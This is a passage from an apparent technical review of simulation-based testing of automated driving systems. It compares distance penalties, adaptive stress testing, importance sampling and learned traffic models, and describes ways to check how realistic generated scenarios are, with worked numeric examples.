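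The average favours seeding because every pair in the first generation of a seeded search has a distance of zero. If these made up 25 of about 107 pairs, the later pairs were about 2.5 from the nearest recording on average, rather than the overall 1.89. The seeded search would then have drifted a long way within a few generations. Over a longer run, seeding alone might lose much of its advantage, and the penalty would have more time to work. Nobody has published a comparison over longer runs for CoCoMagic.

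For short runs like these, seeding alone is the better first choice. Adding the penalty to seeding lowered the average distance by a further 18%, but it also eliminated 16% of the remaining distinct failures and reduced the remaining severity by 24%.

### How many candidates should the penalty affect?

Little published data supports the recommendation to penalise about 60–70% of candidates. Yousefizadeh and colleagues present it as an empirical finding, but they only compare searches with and without the penalty, and report no results for a share of 30% or 90%. In a seeded search, reaching the recommended share would require a very low θ, which would make the penalty stricter in the version where it already reduced severity the most.

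Testers can start from the recommendation and measure the trade-off on their own system. Trying three values of θ with ten runs each would take about nine days if each run took 7.4 hours, as it did with CoCoMagic.

*SaFeR* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different kind of generator, which steers another car towards a collision with the car under test. A setting called the trust region size limits how far the other car's behaviour may depart from a learned model of normal driving. Raising this limit at first helped the generator find dangerous behaviour, but at 50 or 100 the further gain was marginal and realism fell sharply. If θ behaves similarly, testers should look for the value beyond which extra distance brings few new failures.

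### Milder failures can be more useful

A search can raise average severity without teaching engineers more about the system. In *Virtual Test Scenarios for ADAS*, a plain search on an automatic emergency braking system quickly converged on scenarios very far from the German highway recordings. These scenarios gave little insight into the system's performance, because a fatal crash can be unavoidable in such extreme situations. A search that took distance from the recordings into account looked for less extreme scenarios that the system still could not handle.

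The braking example contains both kinds of failure. The crash from a 2 m gap at 80 km/h was almost unavoidable. If the gap is 20 m, just under one second of travel, and the lead car still brakes at 8 m/s², the following car crashes because it takes a full second to start braking. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds would never come closer than 15.6 m, so the 20 m crash points to a delay that engineers can shorten. A search that rewards impact speed would score the 2 m crash higher, so average severity would fall if a penalty moved the search to the 20 m crash.

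The fall in CoCoMagic's severity score from 1.41 to 0.91 may partly reflect this benefit. A score of 0.91 isn't trivial, since the crosswalk test scored only 1.14. But CoCoMagic's severity score measures a difference between two versions, and the published results don't show how many of the lost differences came from situations no system could have handled.

### Seeding can also raise the number of failures

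Seeding reduced the number of failures in CoCoMagic but increased it in *Automated testing for self-driving cars using real-world roads* (Roseboom, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The tests were empty roads in the driving simulator BeamNG, and a test failed if nearly all of the car left its lane. One search started from 30 real roads taken from Google Maps, and the other started from randomly generated roads. Each search had 20 two-hour runs under each of two sets of conditions.

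The search with real roads found more than two failures per run on average, while the search with random roads averaged between zero and just over one. With no speed limit, a run with real roads found more failures than a run with random roads in 88% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With a limit of 70 km/h and a slightly looser definition of failure, it did so in 70%. Both differences are statistically significant. Under the speed limit, the failing roads were about equally varied in both searches. Variety could not be compared without the limit, because the search with random roads never found more than one failure in a run.

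This doesn't show that realism itself produces failures, because the two groups of roads differed in other ways. Roseboom chose the real roads by hand and deliberately included complex or dangerous ones. The real roads were three to six times as long as the random roads and had about twice as many turns. The two searches also changed their roads by different rules. A longer road gives the car more chances to leave its lane, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the search with real roads spent only about half as much time on simulation. A long road may also let the car build up more speed.

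Real roads take more time to use than random ones. Creating and checking them took over half of each run, compared with about an eighth for random roads. Preparing a road by hand took at least five minutes, so the set of 30 took at least two and a half hours. That is longer than a whole run, but a team would have to do it only once.

Seeding probably had opposite results in the two studies because the random tests it replaced differed in difficulty. Roseboom's random roads were short and fairly simple, so the real ones were harder for the car. CoCoMagic's random scenarios can combine any weather with any arrangement of traffic, so the recorded ones were milder. Before choosing a starting method, a tester can simulate a small sample of recorded and random scenarios and see which the system handles worse.

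Seeding may also make no difference, or do harm. In *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025) tested it on simulations of a tanker and two underwater vessels. The searches looked for small changes to a planned route that would make a vessel navigate badly, with closeness to the original route as a second objective. Each search started from slightly altered copies of the route, random routes, or a mixture of the two. Seeding made no difference on one vessel and was significantly worse on another.

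These searches could run for 1,000 generations, far longer than CoCoMagic's. All rewarded closeness throughout and included one exact copy of the original route in the first generation. Seeding therefore had little to add, and filling the population with near-copies may have reduced its variety. This fits the idea that seeding matters most in short searches.

### The same trade-off in newer generators

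Several newer tools generate the movements of other road users with a learned model of traffic instead of searching with a penalty. Their measures of realism include how often cars leave the road and how closely speeds match recorded ones, so the size of the trade-off can't be compared with CoCoMagic's, though its direction often can. *CCFM* (2026) had the highest collision rates of the four generators in its comparison, at 46% and 83% on two driving datasets, but lost some realism. *Adv-BMT* (2025) attributes its slightly less realistic speeds and accelerations to a trade-off with variety.

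A rule against unavoidable crashes doesn't have to remove many useful tests. *SaFeR* reports that when its generator no longer kept a safe way out for the car under test, the collision rate rose to 83%, the highest in that comparison. But the share of scenarios with a solution fell to 53%, so many of the extra crashes revealed little. The generator in *RiskStage* (2026) can check whether the car has a workable response given everything in the scene, not just the attacking road user. This check cut the share of cases with no such response from 15% to 1%, while the number of conflicts stayed about the same.

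The starting point affects results in *RiskStage* too. In 150 attempts, choosing a starting arrangement to suit each scene produced 105 conflicts, compared with 82 when the tool picked one at random from a pool. The share of valid results rose from 53% to 69%. This suggests that a seeded search would benefit from starting with recordings in which a conflict could plausibly develop, though selecting them too narrowly would reduce coverage.

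Testers may not know in advance which balance they want. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, train one model that favours dangerous behaviour and another that favours realistic behaviour. They then blend the two models' parameters:

blend = (1 − λ) × realistic model + λ × dangerous model.

A tester can change λ from 0 to 1 without retraining anything. In CoCoMagic, however, the tester has to run the search again after changing θ, because a new θ changes which tests the search selects as parents for new ones. Scenarios in which a vehicle drives through a building or off the road count as invalid whatever the value of λ.

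### Do nearer failures happen more often in use?

These experiments measured distance from the recordings, severity, variety and, in some cases, whether the car could have avoided the crash. None measured whether failures close to the recordings recur more often in deployment than distant ones, which is the main benefit testers expect from the penalty.

A developer with a fleet could investigate whether failures near the reference set are more likely in real operation, without waiting for crashes. For each failure, engineers would describe the situation that caused it, such as a lead car braking hard less than one second ahead, and then count how often the fleet meets that situation. The descriptions must not use the distance measure, because otherwise failures near the reference set would look common by definition. Engineers should also count in logs recorded after they built the reference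 set.

This is practical for common situations. If a situation occurs once in a million kilometres, a fleet has a 95% chance of meeting it at least once in 3 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h cover that distance in about a month. The same fleet would need more than 850 years to have the same chance of meeting a situation that occurs once in ten billion kilometres. Testers could therefore use fleet logs to show that some near failures are common, but could only set an upper limit on the frequency of most distant failures.

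## Would a probability work better than a distance?

A good estimate of probability would be more useful to testers than a distance. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use a scenario's closeness to recordings as a sign that a failure is likely to appear after deployment, but nobody can convert a dissimilarity of 0.4 into a frequency such as once a week or once a century. A model of how often other road users brake, swerve or step into the road can estimate that frequency. Its estimates are least reliable for rare events, because there is little data on them.

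*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes several purposes for probability models in testing. Falsification looks for any failure, as a plain search does. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure. Failure probability estimation works out how often the system fails overall.

### How adaptive stress testing works

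Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a crash is almost always possible, since an oncoming driver can swerve across at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure and has the largest product of probabilities,

p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …

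A disturbance x is anything random in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. CoCoMagic chooses how a test starts and then lets it run, whereas adaptive stress testing intervenes at every time step:

1. The simulator starts from a given situation.
2. The search algorithm chooses the next disturbances.
3. The simulator applies them, lets the system under test react, and returns how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure has occurred.
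4. The algorithm receives a reward, which plays the part of fitness.
5. The run ends at a failure or when time is up, and the algorithm uses the rewards to choose better disturbances in later runs.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a car approaching a crosswalk with a target speed of 25 mph. Their algorithm controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The reward was:

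- 0 at a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time ran out without one
- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance of the chosen action from its expected value, so more unusual actions receive a larger penalty. A run without a collision receives a huge penalty, so the algorithm looks first for a collision and then for a likely one.

However, −log(1 + M) doesn't rank failures by their probability. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of their density is a constant minus M²/2. Compare a pedestrian who makes one violent swerve with one who strays slightly for ten steps, when everything else goes as expected:

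| Score per step | One step at M = 10 | Ten steps at M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 + M) | −2.4 | −6.9 |
| −M | −10 | −10 |
| −M²/2 | −50 | −5 |

The crosswalk reward ranks the violent swerve above the alternative, even though the swerve is far less likely under the normal model. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) switched to −M, which ranks the two equally. The safest choice is the log-probability itself, which Lee and colleagues used.

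### What the searches found

Koren and colleagues tried three arrangements: a pedestrian starting 2 m from the centre of the near lane, a pedestrian starting 4 m from it, and two pedestrians on opposite sides. They compared a neural network with a tree search, which explores branching sequences of disturbances. Both found collisions in every arrangement. The network's collisions were more likely by the study's own reward, with totals of −62, −1.7 and −52, against −131, −38 and −161 for the tree search. The paper reports that the network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as the tree search. That holds for the first and third arrangements, but in the second the network needed 800,000 steps, or 43% of the tree search's 1.85 million.

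The second arrangement exposed a defect in the car. It did not react to pedestrians until they stepped into the road, so it could hit one who simply kept walking. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame, and Koren and colleagues concede that such collisions don't help a designer improve the car.

They also concede that their pedestrian model is simple. On average, its pedestrians hold their course and speed whatever the car does, while a real pedestrian's movements could depend on attention and the car's position. Under this model, it is unusual for a pedestrian to see the car and stop, but normal to walk in front of it. The total of −1.7 therefore probably overstates how likely that collision is on a real street.

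Lee and colleagues had a much better model, a statistical one built on radar data from the whole US airspace. They used it for the pilots' intended movements when testing a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search started from 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In the other 82, they couldn't tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

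One of these near-collisions had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density depends on the units and on how many time steps the product covers, so it can't be read as a frequency. Another near-collision had a density twelve times as high, but Lee and colleagues judged its combination of manoeuvres very rare in practice. Estimating a rate took a different kind of study, which simulated nearly 6 million encounters from the same airspace model. The probability of a near-collision was 1.74 in 10,000 with a version of ACAS X and 2.18 in 10,000 with the older system.

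The likelihood in adaptive stress testing usually covers only what happens after the start. Koren and Kochenderfer trained one network on a range of starting conditions, with the car 26 to 44 m from the crosswalk and moving at 8 to 14 m/s, but drew all of them with equal probability. CoCoMagic's dissimilarity describes the start but does not account for how likely the later events are. A tester could use dissimilarity for the starting situation and likelihood for what follows.

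Adaptive stress testing can also compare two versions of a system, as CoCoMagic does. Lee and colleagues reward a failure of the new version, penalise a failure of the old one, and add the log-likelihoods from both simulations. Testers may not need a new search after each update. Sitorus and colleagues trained a search that steers several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system. The trained search worked on different encounters, and they could make it effective against another version of that system.

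### Likely failures can be unavoidable and repetitive

A search for likely failures does not favor avoidable ones. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, saw this in a crosswalk test with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that the original reward produced, the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved too close to the car.

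They tried two remedies in separate experiments. The first used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines the proper response to a dangerous situation. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. With one car and one pedestrian, most collisions found using the original reward were not the car's fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. With the new reward, the car had driven improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for over a quarter of the run.

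The second remedy gave each failure a bonus for being far from the failures already found, measured by the average gap between their paths. Unlike a dissimilarity penalty, it rewards distance, and it compares failures with each other instead of with recordings. In the test with two cars, the 25 failures now included four in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies to future work, but testers need both, because variety alone doesn't remove unavoidable failures.

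### When do distance and probability agree?

Structural engineers use a distance to estimate how often something will fail. They first convert every uncertain quantity to a common scale, on which the quantities are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density at distance r from the average is then proportional to

exp(−r²/2),

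so the nearest failure is also the most likely one. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) defines the reliability index β as the shortest distance from the average to the failure region, in standard deviations.

If the edge of that region is nearly flat, β gives the total probability of failure as well. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) states the relationship as

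P ≈ Φ(−β),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For β = 3, the failure probability is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. It rises to 0.023 for β = 2 and falls to 0.00003 for β = 4. The number of attributes makes no difference, because only movement towards the boundary matters.

A slightly curved boundary causes only a small error. In a worked example from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), β was 2.74, which gives a failure probability of 0.00307. A simulation with 10 million samples gave 0.00287, so the estimate from β was about 7% too high.

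### Where the two come apart

The shortcut underestimates the probability of failure if there is more than one failure region. Suppose a car crashes if a sensor error is more than three standard deviations too high or too low. The nearest failure is still at distance 3, but the probability doubles to 0.0027. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) shows how to combine the nearest points of several regions, provided that someone has found them all. A strongly curved boundary can have a similar effect. If a system with two attributes fails everywhere outside a circle of radius 3, the probability is exp(−4.5) = 0.011, about eight times the value for a flat boundary.

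Data that don't follow a normal distribution cause a different error. Suppose the average and standard deviation of the lead car's hardest braking in each encounter are both 1 m/s². A normal model gives braking above 4 m/s² a probability of 0.00135. If the values really follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the probability is exp(−4) = 0.018, nearly 14 times as high. Papaioannou and Straub describe the standard correction, which replaces each value with the point on a standard normal distribution that has the same probability below it. Braking at 4 m/s² then lies 2.1 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.

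The correction can mislead a search when the data form clusters. In the earlier example, half the recordings are at 20 km/h and half are at 80 km/h. Since half the data lie below 50 km/h, the correction places 50 km/h at the centre of the normal scale. A search for the failure nearest the centre would favour this speed, even though nobody recorded it. The distance to the nearest recording avoids this problem.

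When scenarios have many attributes, even the most likely failure can be atypical. If a scenario has 80 independent standard normal attributes, its distance from the average is usually close to √80, or about 9. A scenario with every attribute near the average has the highest density, yet it almost never occurs. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) warns that with many attributes, the area around the nearest failure may contribute little to the total probability. The crosswalk study shows a mild form of this problem. Its neural network kept most sensor errors at zero because that is the most likely value at each step, but a real sensor makes small errors all the time.

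The distance to the nearest recording gives some information about probability if the recordings are a fair sample. With three attributes, halving that distance suggests that similar scenarios are about eight times as common. But an estimate from one neighbour is very rough, since the true density could easily be a twentieth of the estimate or three times the estimate. With the ten nearest recordings, the true density would usually be between half and 1.6 times the estimate. Filtering out near-duplicates makes both estimates invalid.

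A distance penalty also implies something about how common scenarios are. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes a search that adds a weighted probability term to its score. CoCoMagic's penalty instead in effect multiplies the fitness by exp(−c(D − θ)). If that factor were the scenario's relative frequency, the penalised fitness would be severity times frequency, which is a measure of risk. With c at 6.66, scenarios would have to become half as common with every 0.104 that the distance D exceeds the threshold θ. Yousefizadeh and colleagues chose c from pilot runs, not traffic data, so the penalised fitness guides the search but doesn't estimate risk.

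### Correcting the mix of tests

Testers who want a failure rate can change the mix of tests and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a system fails 8% of its tests in rain and 1% in dry weather. If half the tests are in rain, the overall failure rate is 4.5%. If it rains only 5% of the time in operation, the rate to expect there is

0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%.

The same correction works on individual tests. Each test's weight is the frequency of its conditions in operation divided by their frequency in the test set. A test in rain has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a dry test has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With 500 tests of each kind, the 40 failures in rain have a total weight of 4, and the five dry failures have a total weight of 9.5. Dividing the sum, 13.5, by the 1,000 tests again gives a failure rate of 1.35%.

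Most of the uncertainty in this result comes from the five failures in dry weather, because each counts 19 times as much as a failure in rain. The standard error is about 0.43 percentage points, and more tests in rain would hardly reduce it.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the testers drew the tests at random from the situations that occur there, which a search doesn't do. If the search concentrates on hard braking in rain, 8% is the failure rate for those cases, and correcting for the weather doesn't give the rate for ordinary driving in rain. Reweighting CoCoMagic's output therefore can't produce a failure rate.

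### Sampling rare events on purpose

Importance sampling uses the same weights but chooses the mix deliberately, so that dangerous tests come up more often. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, give the estimate as

P = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the sum covers only the tests that fail. N is the total number of tests, f is the density of a scenario in operation and q is the density with which the tester draws it.

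This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the true failure probability is 0.00135, ordinary random testing needs about 74,000 tests to bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. At two minutes per test, as in CoCoMagic, that takes 103 days. If the tester instead draws the critical attribute from a normal distribution centred on the failure boundary, at 3 rather than 0, half the tests fail and each failure gets a small weight. About 340 tests then give the same accuracy, which takes 11 hours.

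The method can also give a wrong estimate with a small calculated error. If there is an equally large failure region at −3, tests centred on 3 will practically never reach it, so the estimate will stay near 0.00135 when the true value is 0.0027. Kinnear and DiazDelaO reduce this risk with niching, a technique from evolutionary algorithms that keeps groups of samples around several failure regions at once. In their numerical examples, it consistently avoided the poor estimates that existing methods gave for some problems of this kind.

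For driving, Feng and colleagues developed test environments in which the other vehicles mostly drive naturally but sometimes act dangerously. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) draws on this work. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Each run with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.001. If the car under test crashes in 20% of those runs, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001, or one in 50,000 encounters.

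This estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 10,000. If the true frequency is one in 2,000, the real crash rate is five times the estimate, and more simulation would not reveal the error. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the simulated traffic against crash data, because natural driving data contain too few dangerous events. The method gives each type of human error a base probability, then adjusts these probabilities so that each crash type occurs about as often in simulation as in reality. It assumes that crashes rise in proportion to the errors that cause them. This assumption holds only for small changes, so the method repeats the adjustment.

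Calibration can correct the totals, but a simulator that produces the right number of rear-end crashes may still produce them in the wrong way. An automated car may also have trouble with behaviour that human drivers handle easily and that rarely appears in crash records.

### Learned models of traffic

A neural network trained on recorded traffic can supply probabilities that nobody could write down by hand. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network in STRIVE, the generator whose crashes a careful braking driver could seldom avoid. STRIVE takes an eight-second recorded scene, keeps the first two seconds and changes the other six. The network represents each car's future movement as a short list of numbers and gives that list a probability. The search moves the cars towards a collision with the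 car under test, with one penalty for improbable lists and another for straying from the original recording. It therefore uses both probability and distance.

The training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it difficult for any car to hit the car under test. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduce both penalties almost to zero for the car closest to colliding, which is where the penalties matter most. The surrounding traffic stays probable, but the car that causes the crash only has to obey a simple model of steering and acceleration. This looser constraint may partly explain the extreme motion that Xiao and colleagues found in STRIVE's scenarios.

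The traffic model still helped. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a version that steered one chosen car without the model, using scenes in which both caused a crash:

| Measure | Without traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking car's acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Attacking car leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to nearest recorded path (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
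| Crashes with a possible escape | 73.4% | 83.5% |

In this comparison, the car under test replayed its recorded path, so it couldn't react. The escape figures also overstate how often the car could have escaped, because the program that searched for an escape had access to the attacking car's future movements.

Testers need to know how often scenarios occur, even when the scenarios look realistic. In an experiment with a car that did react, Rempe and colleagues retuned a simple driving program on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenes. Its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in the generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in the ordinary ones. By the reweighting formula, this retuning reduces collisions overall only if scenes like the generated ones make up more than about 7.5% of driving. A second set of driving parameters, which the program used only when it detected danger,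 avoided the trade-off.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* lists guiding learned traffic models towards danger as one of the main current approaches. *SaFeR* takes this approach. The probabilities in these tools help keep the generated traffic plausible, but estimating a crash rate also requires weighting the tests by how often they would occur.

### What can testers claim from each method?

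| Method | What it needs | Problem where data are sparse | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Recordings and a distance measure | Real but unrecorded situations lose fitness | The failure is close to a recorded situation |
| Adaptive stress testing | A probability for every disturbance | The assumed distribution determines the likelihood | The search found no likelier failure |
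| Learned traffic model | Many recorded paths | The network has to extrapolate | The surrounding traffic moves much as it does in recordings |
| Importance sampling | Accurate frequencies, including those of rare events | Wrong frequencies give a wrong rate | An estimated failure rate |

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, value finding the most likely failure partly because its probability is an upper limit for every other failure. They add that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and that the search can settle on a failure that is the most likely of its kind but not overall. The limit also applies to each failure separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion but a million others are nearly as likely, the total is close to one in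 a thousand.

A probability model needs much more data than a distance penalty. A few hundred varied recordings are enough to start using a distance penalty, but a probability model also has to reflect how often each situation occurred.

A probability can look far more precise than it is when nobody has recorded the event. In the earlier example, the normal model gives braking above 8 m/s² a probability of about one in 800 billion, while the exponential model gives one in 3,000. If 3,000 independent recordings contain no such braking, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Any much smaller figure comes from the assumed distribution, not the data. A large dissimilarity means only that the reference set contains nothing similar, which is less informative but harder to mistake for a measured rate.

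A distance penalty is a reasonable choice while engineers are still finding and fixing defects. To estimate how often the system will fail in service, testers need importance sampling or plain random testing, with frequencies they have checked against real traffic.

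## How can the realism of the finished tests be checked?

A search that penalises dissimilarity tends to produce tests with low dissimilarity, so a low average in the finished tests shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the tests are realistic. A final check that uses the same distance measure has the same weaknesses as the search. CoCoMagic's distance, for example, leaves out the speed of the car under test, so a test with an absurd speed would look as ordinary in the final check as it did during the search. The search also tends to multiply such tests, because a severe scenario that the distance wrongly rates as ordinary keeps its full fitness and is used to generate new scenarios.

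An independent check uses something the search had no access to. The easiest option is to set aside recordings from other days and streets before the search begins. If real snapshots are typically 0.4 from the nearest held-out recording, but the finished tests are 0.9 from the held-out recordings and only 0.2 from the reference set, the tests probably cluster around a few unusual or faulty reference recordings. This check still relies on the distance measure used in the search, so the tester also needs checks that don't use it.

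### Close to real cases, but in the wrong proportions

In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared simulated collisions with real ones, both by the distance between individual cases and by the proportions in each set. The simulated collisions come from DeepScenario, a public collection of scenarios for the driving system Apollo. Its makers generated the scenarios on a map of San Francisco using random choice, greedy search and reinforcement learning. The real collisions come from reports that companies testing automated cars must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

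Of 603 reports, Song and colleagues dropped the older ones, which were hard to read, and those in which a human was driving. They compared the remaining 282 with 1,049 DeepScenario collisions on five attributes: weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The proportions were very different:

| Share of collisions | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5% | 49% |
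| In the dark, with street lights | 33% | 50% |
| With an unusual road condition | 3% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Sideswipe | 17% | 35% |
| Car hits a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

Measured by distance, though, the synthetic collisions looked similar to the real ones. Song and colleagues coded each collision as a list of zeros and ones, removed duplicates and compressed the lists. Of the 24 distinct synthetic cases, 17 exactly matched a real one. On average, a synthetic case was 0.17 away from the nearest real case, while a real case was 0.68 away from the nearest other real case.

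Both results can be true because the duplicates were removed. DeepScenario's collisions cover all 24 combinations of two kinds of weather, two kinds of light and six types of collision. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the 1,049 collisions to 24 cases, and the distances would be the same if 1,000 of the collisions had involved a pedestrian in the rain.

Keeping the duplicates would not solve the problem. California's data contain only one collision with a pedestrian, which happened in clear daylight. DeepScenario has 23 collisions of the same type in the same weather and light, and if it had a thousand more, each would still be just as close to that one real case.

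Comparing 0.17 with 0.68 also makes the synthetic set look more realistic than it is. Once the duplicates are removed, no real case exactly matches another, but a synthetic case can still exactly match a real one. The 17 exact matches count as zero, so the other seven synthetic cases must average about 0.58, which is only a little below 0.68.

The wrong proportions don't prove that DeepScenario is unrealistic either. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they tested in each kind of weather, and if their cars seldom drove in rain, few collisions could happen in rain. San Francisco had precipitation on 19% of days in 2023, but a wet day may have only an hour of rain, so this figure doesn't show how much of their driving was in rain. DeepScenario also uses sunny and rainy weather equally by design, so the 49% mostly reflects that setting.

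The five attributes are also too coarse to separate minor collisions from severe ones, because they don't include speeds, gaps or manoeuvres. Some of the synthetic collision types are uncertain, because DeepScenario stores only six snapshots per scenario, half a second apart. In 122 scenarios, no snapshot showed the car touching anything, so Song and colleagues had to judge the type of collision by eye.

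Testing scenarios in unrealistic proportions does little harm when the tester is looking for defects, and a team may have good reason to test collisions with pedestrians far more often than they happen on the road. But the proportions matter when the tester wants to claim which failures are typical.

### Measuring the whole set at once

Checking one attribute at a time can miss odd combinations. Suppose the recordings show cars at 20 km/h with 5 m gaps and at 80 km/h with 25 m gaps. A test set with 25 m gaps at 20 km/h and 5 m gaps at 80 km/h has the same speeds and gaps as the recordings, but in combinations that never appear in them.

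*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* avoids this by using the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole scenarios and accounts for their proportions. If each set of scenarios is a pile of earth, with an equal share for every scenario, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work here means the amount of earth times the distance it moves.

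A set that copies the recordings exactly would have a Wasserstein distance of zero, although it adds nothing new. The paper therefore splits the recordings into a training set, which the generator may use, and a held-out set. With W for the Wasserstein distance from the generated tests, the score is

W(held-out) + β × (W(held-out) − W(training)),

where β is 0.25 and a lower score is better. The second term penalises tests that are closer to the training recordings than to the held-out ones.

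For example, a scenario might consist only of a gap, which is 10, 20 or 30 m in the training recordings and 14, 22 or 33 m in the held-out ones.

| Generated gaps (m) | Average distance to nearest training recording | W(training) | W(held-out) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 8, 20, 32 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

If each test is compared with its nearest recording, as in CoCoMagic, the first two sets score perfectly and the third scores worst. The Wasserstein distance reveals the flaw in the first set, which repeats one real situation and leaves out the others. Adding the penalty then ranks the third set above the second, because the second only copies recordings.

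The paper evaluates the score on 1,150 recorded scenarios in which the car ahead slows down, taken from 63 hours of driving by 20 people. Tests drawn directly from the training recordings scored 0.97, and tests from the paper's own generator scored 0.84. Tests from generators that used four hand-picked numbers to describe each scenario, and the same smooth curve for every slowdown of the lead car, scored between 2.3 and 4.8.

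The score ranks generators, but a tester can't tell from a value of 0.84 whether the tests are good enough. The score also depends on a distance between individual scenarios and on the weights in that distance. A tester who reuses the distance from the search will miss the same differences between scenarios that the search missed.

### How similar is similar enough?

Significance tests, the usual way to compare two sets of data, are poorly suited to showing that the sets are alike. They will detect differences too small to matter when there are thousands of scenarios, and can miss large ones when there are only a few dozen. Wu therefore uses an equivalence test. The tester first sets the largest difference that would be harmless for the purpose at hand, then accepts the two sets as equivalent only if the data show, with 95% probability, that the difference is within that limit.

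A significance test and an equivalence test can give opposite answers. Wu compared 866 reconstructed German rear-end crashes with a reference set of 5,000 scenarios on four measures. The lead car's change in speed at impact did not differ significantly between the sets, but it failed the equivalence test. The lead car's hardest braking differed significantly but passed the equivalence test. Wu chose the limits in this comparison to show the contrast, so the result can't be used to judge the German data.

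Where a difference lies can matter more than its size. An error in the share of scenarios where the driver brakes at the last moment will distort an assessment of automatic emergency braking, while the same error among drivers who brake early hardly affects it. Wu sorts the reference scenarios into bins of equal size and gives each bin a weight ω for its importance. To find the weights, Wu re-runs the reference scenarios with a model of the braking system and looks at outcomes such as the remaining risk of injury. If P is a bin's share of the reference set and ΔP is the difference in the generated set, the two measures are

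θ = the largest value of ω × |ΔP / P| in any bin

Θ = the sum of ω × |ΔP| over all bins.

In an example for emergency braking, Wu sets the limits at 0.10 for θ and 0.05 for Θ.

Suppose there are five bins, each with 20% of the reference scenarios, and their weights from most to least urgent are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. One generated set has 23% in the most urgent bin and 17% in the next. Its θ is 0.30 and its Θ is 0.09, both above the limits. Another set has the same three-point shift between the two least urgent bins. Its θ is 0.03 and its Θ is 0.012, both well within the limits. In a real assessment, the whole range of likely values has to be within the limits, so a small set can fail because its estimates are uncertain.

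The output of a search will usually fail such a test, because the search is designed to favour urgent situations. Wu designed the method for estimating how many crashes and injuries a system would prevent, which requires the right mix of scenarios. For search-based tests, the bins are more useful for diagnosing problems. Overfilled bins for hard braking are expected. But if nearly all the tests also take place at night, and darkness plays no part in the failures, something in the generator or the starting scenarios probably needs correcting.

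### Asking people

People can notice oddities that nobody thought to put into a formula, but their answers depend heavily on the question. For *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) had 50 people watch simulated test drives, both on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The participants rated how realistic the tests were and explained their ratings.

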